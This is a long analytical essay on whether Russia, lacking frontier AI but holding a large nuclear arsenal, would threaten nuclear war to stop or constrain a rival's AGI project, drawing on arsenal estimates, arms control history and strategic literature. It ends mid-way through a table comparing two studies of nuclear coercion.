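# Russia, behind in AI and armed with nuclear weapons: would it threaten nuclear war over AGI?

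## Russia's arsenal and the terms of the question

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but it makes no advanced AI chips and has none of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Another country is therefore far more likely to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could, for example, write software, draft contracts and plan an army's supply routes about as well as people in those jobs.

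If AGI gave its owner a large military or economic advantage, Russia would have little prospect of matching it soon, but it could still destroy the country that built the AGI. A government in that position might threaten nuclear war, openly or through hints, unless its rival slowed down, stopped or shared its technology. Nuclear leverage is the general term for any use of the possibility of nuclear war to change another state's behaviour.

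Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons and no frontier AI models. Russia stands out because its arsenal is much larger and a good part of it could probably survive an attack.

### The arsenal

The standard public estimates of Russia's nuclear forces come from a small team at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) covers the forces system by system for the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) covers all nine nuclear states for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two give matching Russian totals, but they don't independently confirm each other because the same people produced both.

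Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for strategic forces (the long-range missiles, submarines and bombers that can reach another continent). Kristensen and Korda think the total is nearer 4,400, also with about 2,600 strategic warheads. The difference of about 200 is all in shorter-range, non-strategic weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues call their own estimates of those highly uncertain.

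Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 4,400 usable warheads. About 1,796 are strategic warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, and another 810 strategic warheads are in storage. The remaining 1,794 are non-strategic. Russia normally keeps all of these in storage, though often close enough to their launchers to move them there at short notice. A further 1,020 retired warheads await dismantlement, for a total inventory of 5,420. The estimate of usable warheads was about 90 lower a year earlier, but they attribute most of the increase to their own reassessment of the non-strategic forces.

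The detailed table in the Notebook, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, allows a split by type of launcher:

- Silos hold 126 land-based intercontinental missiles, with 534 warheads assigned to them.
- Mobile launchers, which are heavy vehicles that can leave their bases and disperse, carry 198 missiles with 558 warheads.
- Thirteen submarines have room for 208 missiles, with 928 warheads assigned.
- Sixty bombers have 586 bombs and cruise missiles assigned, none of them on the aircraft in normal times.

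These are all the warheads Russia has for each type, which is more than it deploys. Forty old heavy missiles in silos probably carry five warheads each instead of ten. The newer submarine missiles carry four instead of six, and only about 200 of the bomber weapons are at the bomber bases. After those reductions, the deployed force is 892 warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 for bombers, which add up to the 1,796.

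How much of Russia's arsenal would survive an attack depends on the type of launcher. An enemy can learn where a silo is and aim at it. Bombers on the ground are also vulnerable. Ukrainian drones are thought to have destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95s in June 2025. Mobile launchers are harder to hit because they move, and submarines at sea are harder still. These are the main source of Russia's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Even if a surprise strike destroyed every silo and air base in Russia, one Borei-class submarine on patrol could still fire 16 missiles carrying about 64 warheads.

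Russia's nuclear force may be a little less capable than its size implies. The Sarmat, the heavy missile meant to replace the oldest ones in silos, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. Russian weapons have also performed worse in Ukraine than experts expected, and Kristensen and colleagues think it possible that some of the same weaknesses affect the nuclear forces. These problems hardly matter for a threat, because if only a tenth of the deployed warheads worked, Russia would still have about 180, roughly the entire stockpile of India or Pakistan.

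Russia's lead over the United States is widest in non-strategic weapons. The Russian navy has about 767 of them, the air force 488, air, coastal and missile defence units 307, and the army 232. The United States has about 200 in all. Russia's non-strategic weapons give it options for nuclear use that fall short of an exchange between homelands, and so a wider range of threats to make.

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for the other eight nuclear states, as of January 2026, are these:

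| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The figures for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are little better than informed guesses. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. Russia has more than four times as many usable warheads as the 1,025 held by the six other states in the table, excluding the United States and China, the two leaders in AI.

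### What still limits it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped part of this arsenal until it expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It never covered non-strategic weapons. No treaty has replaced it.

(The estimate of 1,796 deployed warheads looks like a breach of the old ceiling. Much of the gap comes from counting rules, since the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead however many weapons its base held. Kristensen and Korda assume that real deployments are still close to what Russia used to report.)

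Russia now promises only conditionally to observe New START's central limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to them informally for a year after the treaty lapsed. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Washington never formally answered. The Russian Foreign Ministry then declared, in a statement quoted by TASS (2026), that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty. A week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits anyway, but only for as long as the United States did. Moscow thus considers itself free to exceed the limits but says it is choosing not to for now.

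Attempts to turn this into something firmer have not succeeded so far. American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi in February, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal extension (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). By July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, was accusing Washington of preparing to exceed the limits. He conceded that the United States was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads, but said it had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*).

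Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also committed themselves to strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first (Russian officials also use the phrase for the wider military balance). Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI, but he did not include Russia in that remark.

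The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting might become a starting point of sorts, but he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China included (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). Putin's offer of a year of restraint, if it still stands, would expire in February 2027.

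Russia could grow its deployed force fairly quickly after that. About 424 of its 810 stored strategic warheads would fit on missiles in service that now carry less than a full load, and the rest are bomber weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to deploy more warheads. Without breaking any treaty, the extra warheads would give Moscow another means of nuclear signaling, which is using words, exercises, tests or deployments to remind others of the risk of nuclear war. They would not let it destroy anything it can't destroy now.

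### Deterrence, compellence and three uses of leverage

Russia could use an arsenal of this size for different purposes in a dispute over AGI, some much harder to achieve than others. Strategists have long distinguished between deterrence and compellence. Deterrence means threatening harm so that another state does not start an action. The United States, for example, deters a Russian nuclear strike by keeping the ability to retaliate. Compellence, a word the American strategist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means threatening harm so that another state stops or reverses what it is already doing. In 1962, John F. Kennedy used a naval blockade and the threat of force to compel the Soviet Union to take its missiles out of Cuba.

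A state that deters can announce its threat and wait, perhaps for decades. If nothing happens, the threat has worked or was never needed. A state that compels needs the other side to act, so it has to set some kind of deadline, because a demand without one can be ignored indefinitely. It also has to say what would count as compliance, and the other side has to give way in public.

Russia could use its nuclear leverage over AGI in three ways. The first is to demand that a rival stop. Moscow might tell Washington to halt a particular training run or shut down a data centre, and raise the risk of war until it complied. This is a demanding form of compellence, because the rival would have to abandon a project it may consider essential to its own security.

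Moscow could instead let the project go on and demand a share of the technology or guarantees about its use. A share might mean access to the AGI itself, and guarantees might mean Russian inspectors in American data centres or a treaty that bars the use of AGI in any operation against Russian nuclear forces. Either demand is more limited than a halt and leaves room for bargaining over the terms. It is still compellence, because the threat is meant to make the rival share technology it is withholding or accept limits it does not now accept.

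Finally, Moscow could warn a rival against using AGI to attack Russia. For example, it could announce that it would answer with nuclear weapons if an AI system disabled its military command networks or helped to destroy its submarines. This is deterrence, since the rival can comply by not attacking and can still build whatever it likes without sharing it.

Real statements will not always fit neatly into one of these categories. A government may phrase a demand to stop as a red line ("do not go beyond this point"), which sounds like deterrence. It would be deterrence if nobody had begun to work on AGI, but companies are already trying to build it, so a rival could respect the line only by giving up work in progress. A demand for a guarantee against attack can also be mistaken for a warning not to attack. The demand requires a signature or an inspection now, whereas the warning requires nothing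 until someone plans a strike.

A threat is deterrent if the rival can satisfy Moscow without changing what it is doing, and compellent if it must halt something, hand something over or sign something. Vague wording can make it impossible to tell which kind a threat is, and Russian officials may well prefer it. For example, "threats to strategic stability" could refer to an attack on Russian missiles or to the existence of a powerful American AI system.

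The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A Russian promise to retaliate for an attack on its command systems would be good evidence that Moscow might warn against an AI-enabled strike, but very weak evidence that it would risk nuclear war to shut down a data centre in Texas.

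## The case that Russia would threaten nuclear war over AGI

Nobody seems to have argued at length that Russia is the state most likely to threaten nuclear war over AGI. Several writers argue that a country falling behind in AI would take extreme risks to stop a rival from pulling away, but most of them have China in mind, and Russia gets a sentence or a clause. The case for Russia has to be assembled from their work. At its strongest it goes like this:

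1. Russia can't win the race to AGI and can't expect to catch up afterwards.
2. A rival's AGI could end Russia's independence, perhaps by making its nuclear weapons useless.
3. Nuclear weapons are the one field in which Russia is the leader's equal.
4. Russia therefore has more to lose than any other state and fewer other ways to prevent the loss.

If all of this is true, Moscow should make its threat before the AGI is finished, because the threat might not work afterwards. There is a fair amount of published argument that a state could lose its independence by losing an AI race and might risk war to prevent that. The claim that Russia best fits this description is mostly inference.

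### Why the loser might never catch up

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. A government that expects to catch up that quickly has little reason to risk a war, so the argument depends on Russia doubting that it could do the same with AGI.

It might be different because AGI could do AI research. Its owner could set thousands of copies to work on a better system, which would then help to design a better one still. The end point of this "intelligence explosion" would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the point that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A country two years behind at that moment would fall further behind every month. (Most of the literature is about superintelligence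 rather than AGI. It bears on AGI only if one leads fairly quickly to the other, or if Moscow thinks so.)

A large enough AI lead might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use to mean the ability to get one's way by every instrument of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The most alarming form for Russia would be disarmament. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, though other experts doubt it. Patell and Guest also mention crippling cyberattacks and very skilful influence operations, which might bring down a government without disabling its missiles. They aren't at all sure that a decisive advantage is possible, but the risk of war depends on what the threatened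 government believes.

Some American writing would encourage Moscow to believe the worst. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, so the phrase would probably alarm Russian officials. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites his proposal as a clear reason for the Chinese and Russian states to worry about their security.

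Patell and Guest devote their paper to whether Washington could credibly promise not to abuse its advantage, and they conclude that it would be hard. A promise made now would have to bind a future government that is far more powerful and perhaps has different aims. Spending money to show good intentions would prove little, since an aggressive government would willingly spend as much to avoid a war until it was ready. They are more hopeful about cases in which the adversary is unsure whether America will get a decisive advantage or would exploit it, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

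### Sabotage as the expected response

The best-known prediction of how rivals would react is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers will forcibly stop each other from racing to superintelligence. A state that fears for its survival would launch cyberattacks on its rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on them and their power supply. If every government expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

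They argue that American good intentions would not remove the danger, because the United States might keep control of its superintelligence and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and threaten everyone, including itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, adds that a state that alone had superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

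Russia appears in the companion article for general readers, Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Its main example is the United States threatening cyberattacks to stop China. It then predicts a similar response from Xi Jinping if America takes the lead, or from Vladimir Putin, "who has little chance of obtaining the technology first". This supports the premise that Russia can't win. But the article predicts that Putin would threaten sabotage, so it isn't a forecast of Russian nuclear threats.

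Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible attacks on an AI project in order of escalation. The list starts with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, then moves to assassinating leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney notes that a few such explosions could set AI development back by years, and that American defences probably couldn't intercept every missile. The attacker also wouldn't need to know where each data centre was.

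He considers the nuclear rungs much less likely than the cyberattacks, and expects a state to start at the bottom of the ladder, which leaves time to negotiate. This weakens the argument that MAIM would lead to a nuclear threat. The argument is stronger if the lower rungs have already failed, for instance because the Americans have moved their AI chips into hardened bunkers.

### Why Russia might be less willing to wait

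Delaney's analysis is about China, except for a remark that Russia "may have more reason" to attack AI projects because, unlike China, it has no other way to compete. He doesn't develop the idea, but his estimates for China give some sense of how it might work.

He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If China did that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. This is the chance that MAIM slows AI by any means, including purely digital ones, so the chance of a nuclear threat must be a good deal lower.

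Some of these numbers would change if Russia took China's place. Delaney doubts that China would attack partly because it may be confident that it can stay close behind, if necessary by stealing the leader's models. Russia could steal a model too, but it would have far fewer chips to run it on. It therefore has less reason to wait, and the chance of an attack should be higher. Delaney also thinks that Washington might back down, partly because China could slow its own AI programme in return. Russia has no frontier programme to slow, so it could offer less in a bargain, and the chance of American concessions should be lower. Because these changes work in opposite directions, it isn't clear that the product of the probabilities would be higher for Russia than for China.

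Katzke and Futerman make an argument more favourable to the Russian case. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They don't defend these assumptions, but conclude that if both hold, nuclear-armed adversaries, "in particular, China and Russia", would see an American project as a threat to their existence.

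An all-out nuclear attack would still make no sense for such an adversary, since the retaliation would be as bad as what it feared. But it might gamble on a limited attack against data centres and chip factories, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. It might hope that the fighting would stay limited, because Washington would also want to avoid a full nuclear war. The attack would have to come before the AI system was complete. Katzke and Futerman point out that Russian military planners have recently suggested limited nuclear strikes, though not in connection with AI. They also cite a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players' decisions put no real cities at risk.

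Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its adversaries might not grasp what superintelligence means, it might hide its progress from them, or an adversary might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it preferred to keep racing. China could plausibly be in that last position, but Russia could not. On these assumptions, Russia would stay quiet only if it didn't understand what was happening or couldn't see it. Katzke and Futerman don't draw this conclusion themselves, and after naming Russia they write mostly about China. But it follows quite directly, and it is probably the best argument for singling Russia out.

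Russia also has little peaceful leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI project by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but Russia makes nothing comparable. It has capable hackers and saboteurs, however, so the claim that it has the fewest means other than nuclear threats looks like the weakest of the four premises.

### The balance of resolve

Even a desperate state needs some reason to think a nuclear threat would work against a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe the standard reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, Winter-Levy explains, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has the stronger economy or army than on who is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. He calls this the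 balance of nerves, an idea that goes back to Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis.

His example is the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States can push Russia only so far, because on issues that Russians care about enough, they can always make escalation or a nuclear accident more likely, for example by dispersing mobile missiles or putting submarines to sea. Either government can let the danger grow and see who gives in first, without deciding to start a war.

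A little arithmetic shows why the risk of war matters more here than war itself. In the model in Patell and Guest's appendix, a threatened state chooses between starting a preventive war and waiting. War costs it *c*. If it waits and its rival turns out to be aggressive, domination costs it *V*, which they assume is more than *c*. If π is the probability that the rival is restrained, waiting costs (1 − π)*V* on average, and the state prefers war when

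$$(1-\pi)V > c.$$

If domination were twice as bad as war, the state would fight whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to be aggressive. The paper's introduction says that adversaries might consider a risk of nuclear war worth taking to save their sovereignty. But it is hard to believe that Russian leaders would prefer the certain destruction of their country to American domination, so the assumption that domination is worse than war (*V* > *c*) is doubtful for all-out nuclear war.

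A threat doesn't need that assumption. Suppose it brings a probability *r* of nuclear war and lowers the probability of domination by *d*. It is then worth making when

$$dV > rc.$$

If Moscow considered nuclear war ten times as bad as domination, a threat with a 2% risk of war would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of domination by more than 20 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and the second formula extends the model and doesn't appear in the paper. But the example shows how a government that dreads nuclear war could still rationally threaten one.

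The United States must likewise weigh its AGI project against the risk of war. If it would accept at most a 5% risk for the project, and Russia would accept 10% to stop it, the United States should give way first. The argument therefore depends on Russia caring more about the outcome than the United States does. Losing independence is certainly worse than losing a lead in AI, but American leaders may not see the choice that way, since many of them think giving up the lead would let China win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

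Winter-Levy and Lalwani use the balance of nerves to explain why a stronger state can't impose whatever it likes on a nuclear-armed one. Their argument fits a Russian warning against an AI-enabled attack very well. It gives less support to a Russian demand that the United States shut down an AI project on its own soil, because Russia would then be the one imposing its will.

### Now or never

Russia's reason to threaten nuclear war over AGI in advance depends on whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. If its arsenal would still protect it, Russia could let the Americans build whatever they wanted and rely on the arsenal afterwards. Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the same distinction in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the state that has it will not rule the world, and states that lost the race can still defend their own territory.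 If AGI would break deterrence, they argue, weaker states will take extreme measures to preserve it.

The case for a Russian threat requires that Russia's arsenal can frighten Washington today but might be worthless in a few years, or at least that Russia seriously fears this. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes the argument in general terms. Once the actor ahead in AI no longer fears retaliation, it may have nothing to restrain it, so the actor that is behind might see no better option than to start a war before that happens.

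Goldstein and Salib describe some of the extreme measures a government could take. It could spread launch authority among more people, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. It could even hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping the smoke and soot would ruin the climate for everyone. Missile defence would not help against that. They say at least two countries, the United States and Russia, could destroy the planet today. Most other countries have too few warheads to make a convincing threat to ruin the climate, but Russia has enough.

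Rendall and colleagues, writing about China and the United States, offer the most recent academic discussion of whether states would take such risks. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and find it hard to justify a war over something that looks harmless.

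Writers on the subject differ a good deal in whom they expect to react, and how:

| Work | State that might react | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Time | China, with Russia in a clause | Threaten sabotage, mainly by cyberattack |
| Delaney | China, with Russia in one sentence | Anything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes |
| Katzke and Futerman | China and Russia, then mostly China | Attack AI infrastructure, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons |
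| Patell and Guest | "Adversaries" of the United States | Start a preventive war despite the nuclear risk |
| Goldstein and Salib | Any weaker nuclear state | Adopt more dangerous nuclear postures |
| Rendall and colleagues | China or the United States | Risk nuclear war |

Less formal essays follow the same pattern. In *Please don't win the AI race*, China is the threatened state and the Soviet Union appears only as an analogy. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* refers only to "states" that might consider nuclear options when facing permanent subordination. Some research centres on Russia but deals with a different problem. Zatsepina (2026), for example, uses Russia as a case study of how AI in nuclear decision-making could cause misperception and accidental escalation.

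### What would have to be true

The case depends on several factual claims, and some of them could fail without the others:

- Russia can't obtain AGI soon by building it, stealing it or getting it from China. If Moscow expected Beijing to share, it would have much less reason to panic.
- Russian leaders believe that AGI is coming and that it could decide the balance of power. A government that considers it hype won't risk anything to stop it.
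- They could tell that a rival was close while there was still time to act.
- A rival's AGI could endanger Russia's nuclear forces or its political system, or Russian leaders at least think so.
- Nuclear threats can make another nuclear power give up something it considers vital.
- Cheaper measures, such as cyberattacks or better-hidden missiles, would not protect Russia well enough.

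## The case that such a threat would be neither credible nor useful

A sceptic can accept that Russia is hopelessly behind in AI and still expect a nuclear threat to fail. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, because American retaliation would destroy Russia. Letting a rival build AGI might also do Russia great harm, but that harm could be slow or partial, or never come. Washington can make the same comparison and would probably conclude that Moscow was bluffing. States with nuclear weapons also have a surprisingly poor record of forcing other states to do things.

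### Certain destruction against an uncertain loss

Suppose again that Moscow considers nuclear war ten times as bad as American domination. It would then never carry out its threat on purpose, so the threat can frighten Washington only if war might start without Moscow choosing it.

It is also far from certain that a country with AGI could dominate Russia. The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, Russia probably has nothing worse to fear than a loss of wealth and influence, and it survived a severe loss of both in the 1990s.

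The loss might also come too gradually to justify a war at any particular moment. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields. An AI system might be superhuman at writing software years before it is much help in biology or strategy, and its discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing. Moscow would then face a long series of small setbacks, each much less harmful to it than a nuclear war, rather than a single choice between acting today and being dominated tomorrow.

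Mazarr may be wrong about the pace. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, because AI coding agents now do so much of the AI engineering work. Mazarr also concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so a government that expected a sudden and decisive change might act on that belief even if the change turned out to be slow.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

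The most systematic work on whether states would fight over AGI also comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study preventive war, which a state starts in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger. They take rapid progress towards AGI as given and ask what it would do to international politics. Their framework has four variables:

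- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

According to a passage from the RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main finding.

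For Russia, two of the four variables raise the risk of an attack and two lower it. The expected shift in power could be very large, at least if Russian leaders believe in AGI, because Russia has no comparable AI programme to offset it. Moscow has also treated the United States and its allies as hostile for years, so it may well consider further conflict inevitable. However, an attack would not work very well. It might delay American AI by years, but copies of the models and many of the engineers would survive, and some of the chips are in other countries. It would also lead to Russia's own destruction, and it is hard to see how a strong motive could outweigh that.

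The finding about monopolies also weakens the case that Russia would threaten nuclear war. If anything, it is evidence that the United States would be more likely to attack than Russia. The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new means of attack, whereas a state that is behind, which is the only position Russia could be in, has to risk everything on a forecast.

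But this framework is about attacks, and a government can threaten an attack that it would be mad to carry out. So even if preventive war is unlikely, threats of it could be much more likely. The first and last variables suggest why Moscow might want to make such a threat, and the middle two suggest why Washington might not believe it.

Much of this analysis depends on beliefs about AGI, and there is a little experimental evidence that these beliefs matter. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage advocated a more aggressive response. The participants were advising Washington and did not have to fear a nuclear war, so the exercises are weak evidence of how far Moscow would go.

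### Where would Moscow draw the line?

To demand that the United States stop, Moscow would have to specify what it must stop doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove specific weapons from Cuba under United Nations observation, so both sides could tell whether it had complied. Compliance would be harder to define for an AI project. If Moscow forbade training runs above a certain size, a more efficient method might still produce AGI with a smaller one. A ban on AGI itself would be unclear because people disagree about what counts. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong.

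Mazarr objects to MAIM, the stand-off based on sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, partly because he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. A threat might make matters worse by giving the United States a reason to hurry, if it thought it could reach superintelligence before an attack came and then prevent the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made similar criticisms in an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

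He also objects that there are too many targets, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Russia has enough nuclear warheads to hit all of them, but it would need a very large attack. A few warheads on a few data centres would leave most of the American AI industry running and would still invite retaliation. Nuclear explosions high above the United States would need fewer missiles, but Washington would hardly treat them as a limited strike.

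Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would fight a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and the same doubt applies to Russia. Russia would be risking its existence over data centers used mostly to write code and answer questions. Its leaders would have to persuade their own generals that this was sensible, and explain their actions to China and India, whose support Russia needs.

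These arguments have little force against a Russian warning not to use AGI for an attack. Russia would not need to set a threshold for AI progress, because the attack itself would be the trigger. Mazarr argues that Cold War stability depended on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would depend on a standing threat to strike first. A warning against an attack would fit the Cold War pattern, while a demand to halt a training run would be closer to MAIM.

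The United States could also make an attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr similarly proposes dispersed and hardened facilities and a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress.

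Resilience should work well against hackers and saboteurs but would probably do much less against hundreds of nuclear warheads. By blocking milder forms of attack, it might also leave nuclear weapons as Russia's only means of coercion. Reassurance is therefore likely to be the more useful part of these proposals in dealing with Russia.

### The record of compellent threats

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) try to measure whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. They use a dataset of 210 compellent threats of force from 1918 to 2001. Several countries made some of the threats jointly, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these. A threat counts as a success only if the target met all the demands and the challenger didn't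 have to use force.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, and only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons, while non-nuclear challengers succeeded 32% of the time. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for the conventional balance, the stakes and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29% for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one, a difference small enough to be chance. The data therefore show no sign that nuclear weapons help challengers, though they don't show that the weapons hurt. The result held when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted partial compliance as success, and when they measured arsenal size instead of possession.

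They explain the failures partly by what nuclear weapons can do. A state usually demands something like territory or the release of hostages, and a nuclear weapon can't seize either. It can only punish, and using it would bring the attacker sanctions, isolation and new enemies. They also argue that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept these consequences. A state defending itself has much more to lose, so its threats are easier to believe.

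Sechser and Fuhrmann find little sign of the obvious objection, that nuclear states might make harder demands. Only 51% of nuclear states' demands were about territory or who should govern, compared with 72% of other states', and many of the failures were over things the target could easily have conceded. For example, the United States couldn't get its diplomats back from Iran in 1979 by threatening force.

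A different kind of selection is harder to rule out. Countries with more leverage may demand more, so equal success rates could hide an advantage. For example, a strong state that demands a province and a weak one that demands a village might each succeed a third of the time, but the strong state would gain much more. A reviewer in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also bias the comparison.

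The dataset may also be a poor guide to disputes with stakes as high as those of AGI. Sechser and Fuhrmann classify disputes over territory and leadership as high-stakes and disputes over policy as lower-stakes. A Russian demand that the United States abandon an AI project would presumably count as a policy dispute, like a demand that a neighbour stop supporting rebels.

### Why Kroenig found the opposite

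Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published the same year as Sechser and Fuhrmann's first results, reached a much more encouraging conclusion for states with large arsenals. Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opponents in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that the superior side is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. He argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the superior state can take more of them because it would suffer less in a war.

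The two studies measure different things:

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers | Larger and smaller nuclear arsenals |
| Cases | Threats that came with a demand | Crises, with or without a demand |
| Success | The target gives in without a fight | A state achieves its basic goals in the crisis |

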